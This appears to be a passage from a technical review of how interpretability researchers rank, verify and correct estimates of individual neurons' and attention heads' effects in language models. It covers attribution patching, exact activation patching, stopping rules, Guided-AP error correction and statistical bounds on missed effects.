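| Plain estimates only | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the highest-ranked neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
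| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

Exact patching was more accurate and faster than both Hessian corrections. Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step method took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and across the three tasks one Hessian-vector product took as long as roughly 8 to 19 exact patches. Better batching would narrow the difference, but an exact patch would still take less compute because it needs only a forward pass, while a Hessian-vector product also needs two backward passes.

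### Matching the method to the job

| Method | Compute for all components, in forward passes | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with query-key correction | under 6 | effects of single patches |
| RelP | about 4 | effects of single patches |
| GIM | about 4 | joint effects of interacting attention scores |
| Joint Hessian-vector correction | about 11 | single effects mixed with interactions |
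| Integrated gradients, all at once, ten points | about 30 | shares of the joint effect |
| EAP-GP, ten steps | about 50 | scores along a curved path, for circuits |
| Activation patching | one per component | the exact single effect |

Attribution patching with the query-key correction is still the sensible default for ranking attention components and neurons before verification. RelP is the best second ranking because it needs only one more backward pass and often differs from gradient-based scores. A researcher who can run 1,000 verifications could take the first 800 candidates from the main ranking and the other 200 from the top of the RelP ranking, skipping duplicates. If several of those 200 have large effects, the main ranking is missing important components and the researcher should trust it less. RelP is also the better choice for ranking whole-layer outputs when a long prompt makes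 even those too numerous to patch.

For estimating the sizes of a few effects, patching the components is better than correcting the gradient estimate. One forward pass gives each effect exactly, while isolated integrated gradients and Hessian-vector corrections take more compute and only approximate it. These corrections may still help to explain an error, by showing where along the path the metric changes, or to test whether a patching program and a gradient program carry out the same intervention.

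GIM, all-at-once integrated gradients and EAP-GP suit the search for circuits, where many components change together and the estimate should include their interactions. A high score on finding circuits is weak evidence that a method will rank single components well, as GIM's results on single heads show.

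## Verifying candidates in rank order and deciding when to stop

Once every component has an estimate, the researcher spends the rest of the compute on exact measurements, starting at the top of the ranking. The loop has four steps:

1. Sort the components by the absolute value of their estimates.
2. Patch the highest-ranked unmeasured component and record its true effect.
3. Replace its estimate with the true effect and sort the list again.
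4. Go back to step 2, or stop.

Sorting again updates the list of leading components and shows whether any of them still has only an estimate. The remaining candidates stay in the same order because their estimates don't change. In this invented example, a researcher wants the three most important of eight components (all values are absolute).

| Component | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
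| A | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| H | 0.05 | 1.90 |

After two measurements, the top three are B (1.70), C (1.10) and A (0.90), but C's value is still an estimate. After three, they are B (1.70), C (1.30) and A (0.90), all measured, and the next estimate is only 0.70. This is the earliest sensible place to stop, but continuing would be better because the remaining estimates may be too small.

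### Two stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as 1,000 measurements. The other common rule is to stop once new measurements stay below the smallest effect the researcher cares about. Suppose that effect is 0.50 and the researcher stops after two smaller measurements in a row. D is below the threshold, but E is above it and restarts the count. F and G are both below it, so the researcher stops without measuring H, which has the largest true effect.

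Waiting for a longer run of small effects doesn't solve this. The components in the run have estimates of similar size, most of them roughly right. A component like H ranks low because its own estimate failed, and measuring its neighbours in the ranking can't reveal that failure. Suppose a researcher has verified 1,000 of 28,800 attention components, and ten important ones are scattered at random among the other 27,800. The next 50 measurements will all be small about 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the researcher would need about 7,200 more measurements.

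So a run of small effects is a good reason to stop verifying candidates in rank order, but it is weak evidence that no important components remain. Checking for those requires a separate test, such as patching random sets of unverified components.

The last estimate verified does support a weaker conclusion. If the loop stops at an estimate of 0.02 and the smallest effect of interest is 0.50, any missed component must have an estimate at least 25 times too small. Ordinary inaccuracy rarely produces errors that large, but a saturated softmax can. In the earlier example, it made the estimate 94 times too small. If the loop had stopped at 0.30, an estimate less than half the true effect would have been enough to cause a miss. A researcher can use the ratio of the smallest effect of interest to the last estimate verified as a guide when choosing a budget.

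### The cost of verified recall

To compare screening methods, Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify down the ranking until all of the $K$ components with the largest true effects have been measured. Let $E$ be the compute for the estimates and $r_i$ the position in the ranking of the component with the $i$-th largest true effect. The cost of verified recall is

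$$C(K) = E + \max(r_1, \ldots, r_K)$$

Suppose the screen ranks the component with the tenth-largest effect 300th and the nine with larger effects above it. If the screen takes 4 passes and each check takes one, finding the top ten takes 304 passes. With a perfect ordering and no screen, it would take 10.

The worst-ranked of the ten components alone determines how many passes it takes to find them all. If the other nine were all in the first 25 places, finding those nine would take at most 29 passes, and finding the last one would take the remaining 275. Kramár and colleagues therefore also report the number of passes needed to find 90% of the top $K$. Both figures require knowing the true effects in advance, so researchers can use them to test methods but not to decide when to stop.

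A method may do well for the top five components and badly for the top 500. To summarise performance in one number, Kramár and colleagues divide each cost by that of a perfect ordering, $K$, and take a geometric mean with weights of $1/K$:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

A perfect ordering scores 1. Each order of magnitude of $K$ has similar total weight. If $K$ runs from 1 to 1,000, values below 10 carry 38% of the weight, values from 10 to 99 carry 31%, and larger values carry 31%.

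This makes the score sensitive to the compute used before verification begins. Suppose two screens rank every component perfectly, but the first takes 4 passes and the second takes 78, about the most AtP\* would take on Pythia-12B. Finding the top 1,000 components takes 1,004 passes with the first and 1,078 with the second, a difference of only 7%, yet their summary scores are 1.6 and 6.2. A researcher who wants several hundred components should instead compare the total passes each screen needs at that value of $K$.

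### The Pythia experiments

Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of these methods in 2024. They used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters, and measured the change in the log probability of the clean prompt's next token. They tested attention components and neurons separately, on three single prompt pairs and two larger sets.

| Prompts | Pairs | What differs | Components in the cost comparison |
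|---|---|---|---|
| City and country | 1 | Barcelona or Beijing | neurons |
| Indirect object | 1 | the name of the giver | attention |
| Random text | 1 | everything | both |
| Indirect object, six names | 120 | the name of the giver | attention |
| "A" or "an" | 100 | the object named | neurons |

Each "a" or "an" prompt is a request to pick up an object, cut off just before the article. The clean prompts use ten objects that take "a", such as a boat, and the contrasting prompts use ten that take "an", such as an apple. Each prompt starts with two completed examples because the smaller models did poorly without them.

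The random pair tests whether attribution patching depends on well-matched prompts. In the other pairs only one word differs, so most activations change little and a linear estimate has a good chance of working. The random pair consists of two unrelated fragments from the Pile, a large text dataset, one about a worry over a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Patching between them changes far more of the model's computation.

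### Searching without gradients

The experiments compared attribution patching with four kinds of search that use only exact patching.

**One-by-one patching** measures components in random order. Finding the ten most important of 28,800 components this way takes about 26,200 measurements on average. A better version for many prompt pairs works in rounds. Each round patches every unverified component on one new pair, ranks the components by their average effect so far, and fully measures the highest-ranked ones. With 28,800 components and 120 pairs, it would fully measure 240 components per round, so the single-pair patches and the full measurements take about the same compute. This works well when an important component has a large effect on most of the pairs.

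**Subset sampling** patches a random set of components in each run. Every component has the same small probability $p$ of being in the set, and Kramár and colleagues tried 1% and 3%. A component's estimate is the average effect of the runs that included it minus the average effect of the runs that did not:

$$\hat{I}_{SS}(n) = \overline{I}_{\text{with } n} - \overline{I}_{\text{without } n}$$

The researcher then verifies components in order of the absolute value of this difference. Every run supplies information about every component, and each run can use a different prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs takes no extra runs. The difference is noisy, however, because when $p$ is 1%, only about 10 of every 1,000 runs patch a given component, and in a set of 28,800 components each of those runs also patches nearly 300 others. A larger $p$ would patch each component in more runs, but larger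 values did consistently worse in early trials.

**Block search** shuffles the components into fixed blocks and patches each block as a unit. It then goes through the blocks from the largest effect to the smallest, measuring every component inside. Small blocks take more runs to test because there are more of them, but large blocks require measuring more irrelevant components. Suppose ten of 28,800 components matter, each is in a different block, and the block effects identify those ten blocks perfectly. Blocks of 20 would need up to 1,640 measurements, blocks of 60 up to 1,080, and blocks of 250 up to 2,616.

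**Hierarchical search** nests small blocks inside larger ones. It keeps a queue of blocks, measures the one with the highest priority, splits it and adds the parts to the queue. The parts' priority comes from the measured effect of the block that contained them, and it can never exceed that block's own priority. Kramár and colleagues split each block into three, for a reason that is easiest to see when only one of $N$ components has any effect. With $B$ parts per split, the search passes through $\log_B N$ levels and tests up to $B$ blocks at each, which takes

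$$B \log_B N = \frac{B}{\ln B}\,\ln N$$

measurements. The fraction is smallest at $B = e \approx 2.72$, so the best whole number is 3. For 28,800 components this gives about 28 measurements, compared with 30 for splits of two and 45 for splits of ten.

Subset sampling, blocks and hierarchical search all assume that the effect of patching a set is close to the sum of its members' effects, but this can fail in real networks. Opposite effects within a block can cancel, hiding an important component. If a block contains two components that back each other up, patching both may have a large effect even though patching either one alone has almost none. For subset sampling, Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact only in pairs, the average error in a component's estimate is $p$ times the sum of its interactions, which is another reason to keep the sets small.

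### What the experiments found

Attribution patching found the most important components with much less compute than any of the other searches, and AtP\* improved on it. The other searches still beat patching every component in random order. If anything, the comparison favoured the other searches. Unlike attribution patching, subset sampling, blocks and hierarchical search have settings to tune, such as block sizes from 2 to 250, and Kramár and colleagues reported each method with the setting that gave its best summary score.

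Finding 90% of the top components took less compute than finding all of them, and AtP\* ranked only a small minority of components badly. In GPT-2 Small, a single head can cause this difference. Zhang and Wang compared the 20 attention heads that attribution patching ranked highest with the 20 that had the largest true effects, and 19 matched. The missing head was most likely L4H11, which had the seventh-largest effect but was ranked 27th. If so, finding all of the top 20 takes 27 measurements, and so does finding just the top seven.

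On the random prompt pair, attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective. This suggests that the method doesn't need prompts that isolate one behaviour, but Kramár and colleagues call the evidence tentative. They tested only one such pair, and they chose it because the smallest model could still predict the next token well on both fragments.

Over many prompt pairs, attribution patching continued to do well, especially with the query-key correction.

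### Which variant to use

Kramár and colleagues base their recommendations on the size of the components and the number of prompt pairs.

| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | attribution patching with the query-key correction |
| Neurons | AtP\* | plain attribution patching |
| Layers or groups of layers | ordinary patching, or blocks if there are too many | ordinary patching, or subset sampling if there are too many |

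Neurons over many pairs need neither correction, because gradient dropping helps less there and the query-key correction doesn't apply to them.

Kramár and colleagues also allow for skipping verification when false positives don't matter. Skipping is rarely worthwhile on a single prompt pair, because 100 exact checks take less than a second at the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-9B. It makes more sense with hundreds of long prompts, or when another experiment will test the candidates anyway.

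The recommendations are based on experiments with five sets of prompts and one family of models. Most of the prompts were short and had a clear right answer. The experiments measured how well each method ranked components, so they don't show how close the estimates were to the true effects. Kramár and colleagues didn't check whether the top components matched those earlier researchers identified by hand. They expect the results to carry over to other language models but can't rule out different behaviour, particularly in the largest ones.

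### Later tests on other models

Later studies cover more model families, but they report how well the rankings agree, or what can be found with a fixed budget, rather than the compute needed for verified recall. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching's ranking of attention heads with the ranking by true effects, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the right order.

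A screen with a low tau can still be useful, because tau counts every pair equally, including the many pairs of heads that hardly matter. On GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.57, but the top 20 were almost entirely right. The very top of the list can be less reliable. On a task where GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year, the five highest-ranked heads included 70% of the five most important, so a researcher who wants five heads should verify several times that many.

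Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the loop itself. On Gemma-2-9B, about 256 measurements per layer, covering less than 2% of the layer's neurons, were enough to find nearly all of the ten largest effects. This was at most about 26 times as many measurements as a perfect ordering would have needed.

In Wulff and Cangelosi's study of robot models, the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects across layers was 0.97 for GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, changing direction words in the instruction had a negative effect under exact patching, but attribution patching predicted a positive effect, larger than for any other kind of change. A wrong sign alone doesn't affect a ranking by absolute value. The estimates for other changes in π0.5 are a greater concern for screening because they were increasingly too small in later layers, which would lower those layers' ranks.

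### When the goal is accurate effects

Finding the largest effects takes far fewer measurements than estimating every effect accurately. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many neurons they had to verify, in rank order, to bring a layer's average error below a target. They used the same measure of error as in their comparison with AtP\*. Each cell gives the number of measurements needed for an error of 1%, then for 0.5%.

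| Model | Neurons per layer | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 2,416 / 8,128 | 5,664 / 9,904 | 32 / 5,472 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 8,016 / 12,608 | 0 / 2,144 | 16 / 1,936 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 6,016 / 15,552 | 6,736 / 15,920 | 16 / 6,672 |

The zero means the plain estimates already met the target. In the other cells, reaching 0.5% required measuring between 11% and 72% of the layer. After the first few hundred neurons, most of the remaining error is spread over thousands of small effects, so each measurement removes very little of it.

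Finding the largest effects and lowering the average error can conflict. On attention heads in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared verifying heads in order of estimated effect with choosing them by the predicted size of their errors. In one setting, choosing by predicted error reduced the average error by 11%, but it found only 97.0% of the ten largest effects, compared with 99.2% when choosing by estimated effect. Estimated effect is therefore the better guide for finding important components, even when another order would give a lower average error.

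## Using exact measurements to correct the estimates left unverified

Each exact measurement replaces one component's estimate and also shows how far off that estimate was. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses these errors to adjust the unverified estimates.

This correction works when components' errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. If a random sample of neurons shows that gradient estimates of their effects are typically 0.08 too low, adding 0.08 to all the unmeasured estimates should improve most of them. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from machine learning. The method averages the predictions for all items, then adds the average difference (exact minus predicted) from a small random sample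 with exact measurements.

### The procedure for one prompt

Zhang and colleagues allow 256 exact measurements for each layer of neurons and divide them as follows:

1. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of their estimates and cut the list into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group. These 64 form the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its true effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
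4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Keep the exact values for all 256, and add the median error to every other estimate.

In an invented example, nine components are ranked A to I, and the budget is five measurements. The pilot uses three measurements, one on a component drawn at random from each of three rank groups (A to C, D to F, G to I). The components drawn are C, E and H.

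| Component | Estimate | True effect | Error | Guided-AP's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | 1.90 | −0.50 | 1.90 (verified) |
| B | 1.80 | 1.40 | −0.40 | 1.40 (verified) |
| C | 1.20 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.90 (pilot) |
| D | −0.70 | −0.58 | +0.12 | −0.62 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 (pilot) |
| F | −0.40 | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.32 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.11 | 0.38 |
| H | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.12 (pilot) |
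| I | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.18 |

The pilot errors are −0.30, +0.10 and +0.08, so the median is +0.08. After the shift, the four unmeasured components have a total absolute error of 0.10. Using all five measurements on the largest estimates, A to E, would leave F to I uncorrected, with a total error of 0.38.

The mean of the pilot errors is −0.04, because C's large error outweighs the other two. Shifting by the mean would raise the total error on the same four components from 0.42 to 0.58. Real layers also contain a few very large errors. With the same pilot measurements on Gemma-2-9B, shifting by the median cut the error on indirect object identification by 17%, while shifting by the mean cut it by 5%. On factual completion, the two did about equally well.

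### When the shift beats verification alone

The pilot takes measurements away from the top of the ranking, so the shift has to earn them back. Zhang and colleagues express the reduction in total absolute error, compared with spending the same number of measurements on the largest estimates, as

$$\text{gain} = H - E - C$$

Here $H$ is the error that the best shift would remove from the unmeasured components. $E$ is the extra error from estimating that shift with a pilot. $C$ is the error that the skipped verifications would have removed, minus the error that measuring the pilot components removed.

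In the example, the best shift (0.10 or slightly more) would reduce the error of D, F, G and I from 0.42 to 0.04, so $H$ is 0.38. The pilot's shift leaves an error of 0.10, so $E$ is 0.06. Measuring H instead of D adds 0.12 − 0.08 to the error, so $C$ is 0.04. The gain is 0.28, which matches the fall from 0.38 to 0.10. If the errors of D, F, G and I had been evenly split between positive and negative, $H$ would have been close to zero and the pilot would probably have been a waste.

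On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the best shift would have removed about 27.4% of the error left by verification alone. Estimating it from 64 neurons lost 0.8 percentage points, and displaced verifications lost another 0.4. Both losses are small for understandable reasons. The displaced measurements come from the bottom of the verified list, where each one removes little error. And a median needs few samples. With $n$ pilot measurements, the pilot's median lies between the $\tfrac12 - t$ and $\tfrac12 + t$ quantiles of all the errors with probability at least

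$$1 - 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 64 measurements and $t = 0.17$, the pilot's median therefore has at least a 95% chance of lying between the 33rd and 67th percentiles. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, so a pilot of 64 works as well for a layer of 25,600 neurons as for one of 14,336, if the errors have the same distribution. In a separate test, pilots of 32 and 64 did about equally well.

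On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations, depending on the task. The correction can still help when the majority is smaller, if the median error is large compared with the spread around it.

### Why the top-ranked errors mislead

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method of skipping the pilot, verifying the 256 largest estimates and using the median of their errors as the shift. Across three tasks in each of three models, this raised the error in eight of the nine settings. On Gemma-2-9B, the error nearly doubled for indirect object identification and rose by 80% for subject-verb agreement, but fell by 3% for factual completion, the only improvement in any setting. On Qwen3-32B, the error for subject-verb agreement nearly quadrupled.

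In the toy case, the top five errors have a median of −0.30, while every unmeasured component has an error of about +0.10. Using that median to correct the unmeasured estimates would raise the total error from 0.38 to 1.58. Components at the top of the ranking often combine a large change in activation with a steep gradient, which leaves more room for error. Some also rank high because the gradient overestimated their effects, and an underestimated component with the same true effect is less likely to make the list. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states the general requirement that the measured errors must come from the same population as the unmeasured ones, or the correction can't remove the bias.

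The rank groups matter little, since a simple random sample of the same size did just as well on Gemma-2-9B. Random selection keeps the sample representative. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a more flexible option, in which the researcher measures items with unequal but known probabilities and weights each measured error by one over its probability. This keeps an estimated average unbiased. Weighting can't make errors from only the top 256 components representative, because components below the cutoff had no chance of selection. The method also corrects a mean, which was the weaker choice here.

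Guessing the shift without measuring any errors didn't work either. Zhang and colleagues shifted the unverified estimates so that the median estimate was zero. On two tasks the results were slightly worse than with unshifted estimates, and on the third they were almost identical.

### Accuracy and running time

In the main comparison, verification alone runs for the same time as Guided-AP. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average error per neuron was, followed by its remaining error as a share of the layer's total effects. Each result covers three layers, and the times are per layer on L40S GPUs.

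| Model and hardware | Task | Reduction in error | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, one GPU | Indirect object | 17.4% | 0.94% | 2.08 |
| | Factual completion | 26.2% | 1.20% | 1.30 |
| | Subject-verb agreement | 19.9% | 0.71% | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-14B, two GPUs | Indirect object | 24.0% | 1.34% | 2.95 |
| | Factual completion | 12.3% | 0.57% | 1.67 |
| | Subject-verb agreement | 10.9% | 0.58% | 1.64 |
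| Qwen3-32B, four GPUs | Indirect object | 17.3% | 1.09% | 6.52 |
| | Factual completion | 17.5% | 1.09% | 3.54 |
| | Subject-verb agreement | 13.7% | 0.66% | 3.55 |

Guided-AP consistently reduced error. On Gemma-2-9B, it had the lower error in 96 to 98 of the 100 prompt groups for each task. The evidence for the largest model is more limited because indirect object identification was tested on only 10 prompt groups. Patching every neuron in a Gemma layer took 53 to 125 seconds, more than 40 times as long as Guided-AP on the same prompts. Guided-AP was also more accurate and much faster than the Hessian-vector corrections in this comparison.

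The error was already small before correction. On the Gemma prompts used to compare methods, uncorrected attribution patching was off by 1.4% to 1.8% of a layer's total effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy the researcher needs. Verification alone takes 16.4 seconds per layer to reach 1% error on indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, nearly eight times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 verifications reach that target in 0.43 seconds, a third of Guided-AP's time. On factual completion, Guided-AP still has an error of 1.20% with 256 measurements.

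Some of the gain probably comes from correcting rounding errors. Every measured effect is a patched metric minus the same clean metric, so a rounding error in the clean metric shifts all the effects equally, and the pilot's median will include it. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against effects whose final readout used 64-bit arithmetic, the reductions on Gemma-2-9B fell to 10%, 23% and 15%. On Qwen3-14B, the reduction for subject-verb agreement fell from 11% to 4%. Most or all of the gain returned when Guided-AP's own measurements also used the 64-bit readout. For estimating effects this small, it is better to compute the final step in 64 bits.

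### Learning errors across prompts

The error in a component's estimate can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B and 784 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an H100 GPU. They made 1,600 exact measurements of heads with large estimates on 50 groups of calibration prompts, then evaluated the results on 100 other groups.

These measurements can correct the estimate of a head's average effect. The researcher averages the head's gradient estimates over the new prompts, which need no exact measurements, then adds the mean error found for that head during calibration. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5, although calibration had covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the calibration measurements directly as average effects, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times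 more error than the correction across the six combinations of model and task.

On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. A correction $\bar c$ improves an average whose error is $\bar e$ only if the two have the same sign and $|\bar c| < 2|\bar e|$. Choosing measurements by the size of the estimate can violate both conditions. Suppose a head's error is −0.6 on the fifth of prompts where its estimate is large, and +0.1 on the rest. Its average error is −0.04. If calibration measures the head only when its estimate is large, the correction is −0.6 and the size of the error grows from 0.04 to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with this kind of selection bias. They found no clear gain on subject-verb agreement in either model.

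For attention heads, the bias looks avoidable. At about 0.009 seconds per exact check, measuring every head in Qwen3-8B on 50 prompts would take between eight and nine minutes. Every head would then have errors measured on a representative set of prompts. Measuring millions of neurons this way isn't practical, but a researcher could still choose the prompts for each measured neuron at random.

The calibration data can also show which heads to verify on later prompts, based on the typical size of each head's error, ignoring its sign. A head whose error alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 has an average error of zero, so a fixed correction doesn't help, even though every estimate is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues predict the size of the error from the head's identity and its current estimate, then verify the heads with the largest predicted errors.

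With 16 verifications per prompt and total compute projected to 10,000 prompts, learned selection lowered the error on indirect object identification by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5. On factual completion, it raised the error by 20% and 18% in the two models, because the largest estimates already included the largest errors. With 128 verifications per prompt, replacing the exact calibration measurements with randomised estimates of each head's curvature reduced the error on factual completion by 31% to 35%.

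Calibration also takes many prompts to become worthwhile. Where correcting the averages helped, it broke even with verification alone after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection with 16 verifications per prompt needed 1,900 to 24,000 prompts in the cases where it broke even at all. These break-even points are projected from measurements on shorter runs. At the speed above, patching every head in Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts takes about 17 minutes and leaves no estimates to correct, so learning across prompts makes little sense for a study of that size.

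### A shortlist or accurate effect sizes

Guided-AP does little for a researcher who wants only a list of important components, because verification alone found nearly all of the ten largest effects in each Gemma-2-9B layer. Adding the same small number to every unmeasured estimate barely changes their order. If saturation gives a neuron an estimate of 0.01 when its true effect is 2.0, the shift leaves it near the bottom of the ranking, and a pilot of 64 neurons has a 0.4% chance of including it in a layer of 14,336. Correcting the averages across prompts didn't clearly improve the top ten either.

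Scores can also produce a useful shortlist even when their errors make them useless for estimating effect sizes. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection, few enough to measure every effect exactly by replacing a connection's signal with its average from other stimuli. Gradient scores designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the exact effects, while scores designed for deleting the connection had a correlation of only 0.126. Yet the mismatched scores ranked a connection from the true top 20 above a randomly chosen other connection 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched scores. The mismatch reduced the number of correct entries in the first 20 from about 13 to 10, so a researcher would need to verify well past 20. The fly model is recurrent and much smaller than a language model, so the exact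 figures may not carry over.

Effect sizes matter when the researcher wants to add effects, compare layers or tasks, or describe how widely a behaviour is spread across a network. An error of 0.0005 is negligible for a single neuron, but if all 14,336 neurons in a layer share it, their summed effect is wrong by about 7.2. In the experiments on attention heads, the errors in the average effects mostly had the same sign, so very little would cancel in a sum. The net error was 81% to 96% of the total absolute error.

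The mean error of a random sample is the right correction for a sum or a layer average, even though the median is better for individual estimates. Suppose the average estimate in a layer is 0.0020, and 64 randomly chosen neurons have a mean error of +0.0004 with a standard deviation of 0.0016. The corrected average is 0.0024. Because the estimates for the whole layer are known, the 95% interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for means gives a margin of error of about ±0.0004. A few huge errors can make this interval unreliable, so it is safer to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and use the sample only for the rest.

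High precision on each prompt is wasted if there are too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 Small and found that an effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With that much variation, an average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and reaching 1% would take 2,500 prompts. A researcher studying a general behaviour will usually gain more from adding prompts than from reducing a 1.3% error to 0.95%.

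Even an exact measurement gives only the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model responds normally. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note that patching components one at a time generally can't show whether a head's effect would stay the same after an earlier head changed. They tested this on one pair of heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The interaction is small for this pair, but it is larger than the errors Guided-AP corrects, and other pairs may interact more strongly.

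## Bounding the largest effect the screen could have missed

After verification, the researcher has exact effects for the top candidates and only estimates for the other components. Kramár and colleagues propose a diagnostic that puts an upper limit on the effect of any unverified component. The researcher patches random subsets of these components, estimates each one's effect from the results, and finds the smallest effect size that the data rule out for all of them. The diagnostic doesn't use gradients, so the saturation and cancellation errors that distort the ranking don't affect the bound.

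### Patching random subsets of the remainder

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the top $K$ components in the ranking and leave them unpatched throughout.
2. For each run, include every other component in the subset independently with the same small probability $p$.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. If there are many prompt pairs, draw one at random for each run.
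4. After $m$ runs, divide the runs for each component into those that patched it and those that didn't. Record the number of runs in each group, their average and their standard deviation.

As in ranking by subset sampling, the estimated effect of component $n$, written $D_n$, is the average effect of patching subsets that include $n$ minus the average for subsets that don't. If effects add, the other components contribute the same amount to both averages, apart from chance, so subtracting leaves only the effect of $n$. For example, if the log probability falls by 0.11 on average when a subset includes a certain neuron and by 0.08 when it doesn't, the neuron's estimated effect is −0.03.

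*Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses this kind of calculation, called maximum sample reuse, to value training examples. It cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of $n$ compared with drawing separate samples for each of $n$ examples. But its variance is high, as *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) explains, because the outcome for a whole subset is usually much larger than any one member's contribution.

This is why the researcher sets aside the top components. On one prompt pair, if effects add, the variance of the outcomes is

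$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\sum_n I(n)^2$$

A few large effects can dominate the variance because it depends on the squares of the effects. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1 when $p$ is 0.03. If the researcher had left ten components with effects of 1.0 in the pool, it would be 0.55, and the same precision would take 30 times as many runs.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduces COAR, which also disables random subsets of components but then fits a linear model to predict the outcome from which components were disabled. Regression can account for the effects of the other components in each subset, while a simple difference of averages leaves their effects in as noise. But ordinary regression needs more runs than components, which is impractical for millions of neurons.

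### A test that starts by assuming a large effect

In most significance tests, the null hypothesis is that an effect is zero. Failing to reject it is weak evidence that the effect is small, because the data may be noisy. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a different null hypothesis for each component, that its true effect is at least some threshold $\theta$ in absolute value, and the researcher needs enough data to reject that hypothesis. Drug researchers take the same approach when they test whether two products are equivalent. Their null hypothesis is that the difference between the products lies outside agreed limits (*On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies*, 2023).

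The test itself is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of runs to have different sizes and variances. Let $m_+$ and $s_+$ be the number of runs that patched the component and their standard deviation, and $m_-$ and $s_-$ the same quantities for the other runs. Then

$$\text{SE}_n = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{m_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{m_-}}, \qquad t_n = \frac{\theta - |D_n|}{\text{SE}_n}$$

The p-value is the probability that a variable with Student's t-distribution exceeds $t_n$. The degrees of freedom, which set the exact shape of that distribution, are approximately

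$$\nu_n = \frac{\left(s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_+^4}{m_+^2(m_+-1)} + \dfrac{s_-^4}{m_-^2(m_--1)}}$$

A small p-value means an effect as large as $\theta$ would rarely produce a difference as small as the one observed. In the invented example below, the standard error is 0.0059 for all three components and the threshold is 0.05.

| Component | Difference $D_n$ | $t_n$ | p-value | Smallest threshold rejected at 99% |
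|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 7.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| B | −0.029 | 3.6 | 0.0002 | 0.043 |
| C | 0.041 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.055 |

The researcher can rule out an effect of 0.05 for A and B but not for C. To bound the effect for all three, the researcher takes the largest p-value, 0.06, and raises the threshold from 0.05 until that p-value falls to 0.01. This happens at a threshold of 0.055, which is the 99% bound for the whole group.

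Kramár and colleagues find the threshold by binary search. There is also a direct formula. If $t^*_n$ is the value that the t-distribution exceeds 1% of the time (about 2.34 here), then

$$\theta_{\text{bound}} = \max_n \left(|D_n| + t^*_n\,\text{SE}_n\right)$$

The paper's appendix describes searching for the largest threshold with a small enough p-value, but the main text describes searching for the lowest. The main text is right because raising $\theta$ always raises $t_n$ and lowers the p-value, so every threshold above the bound passes the test and there is no largest one.

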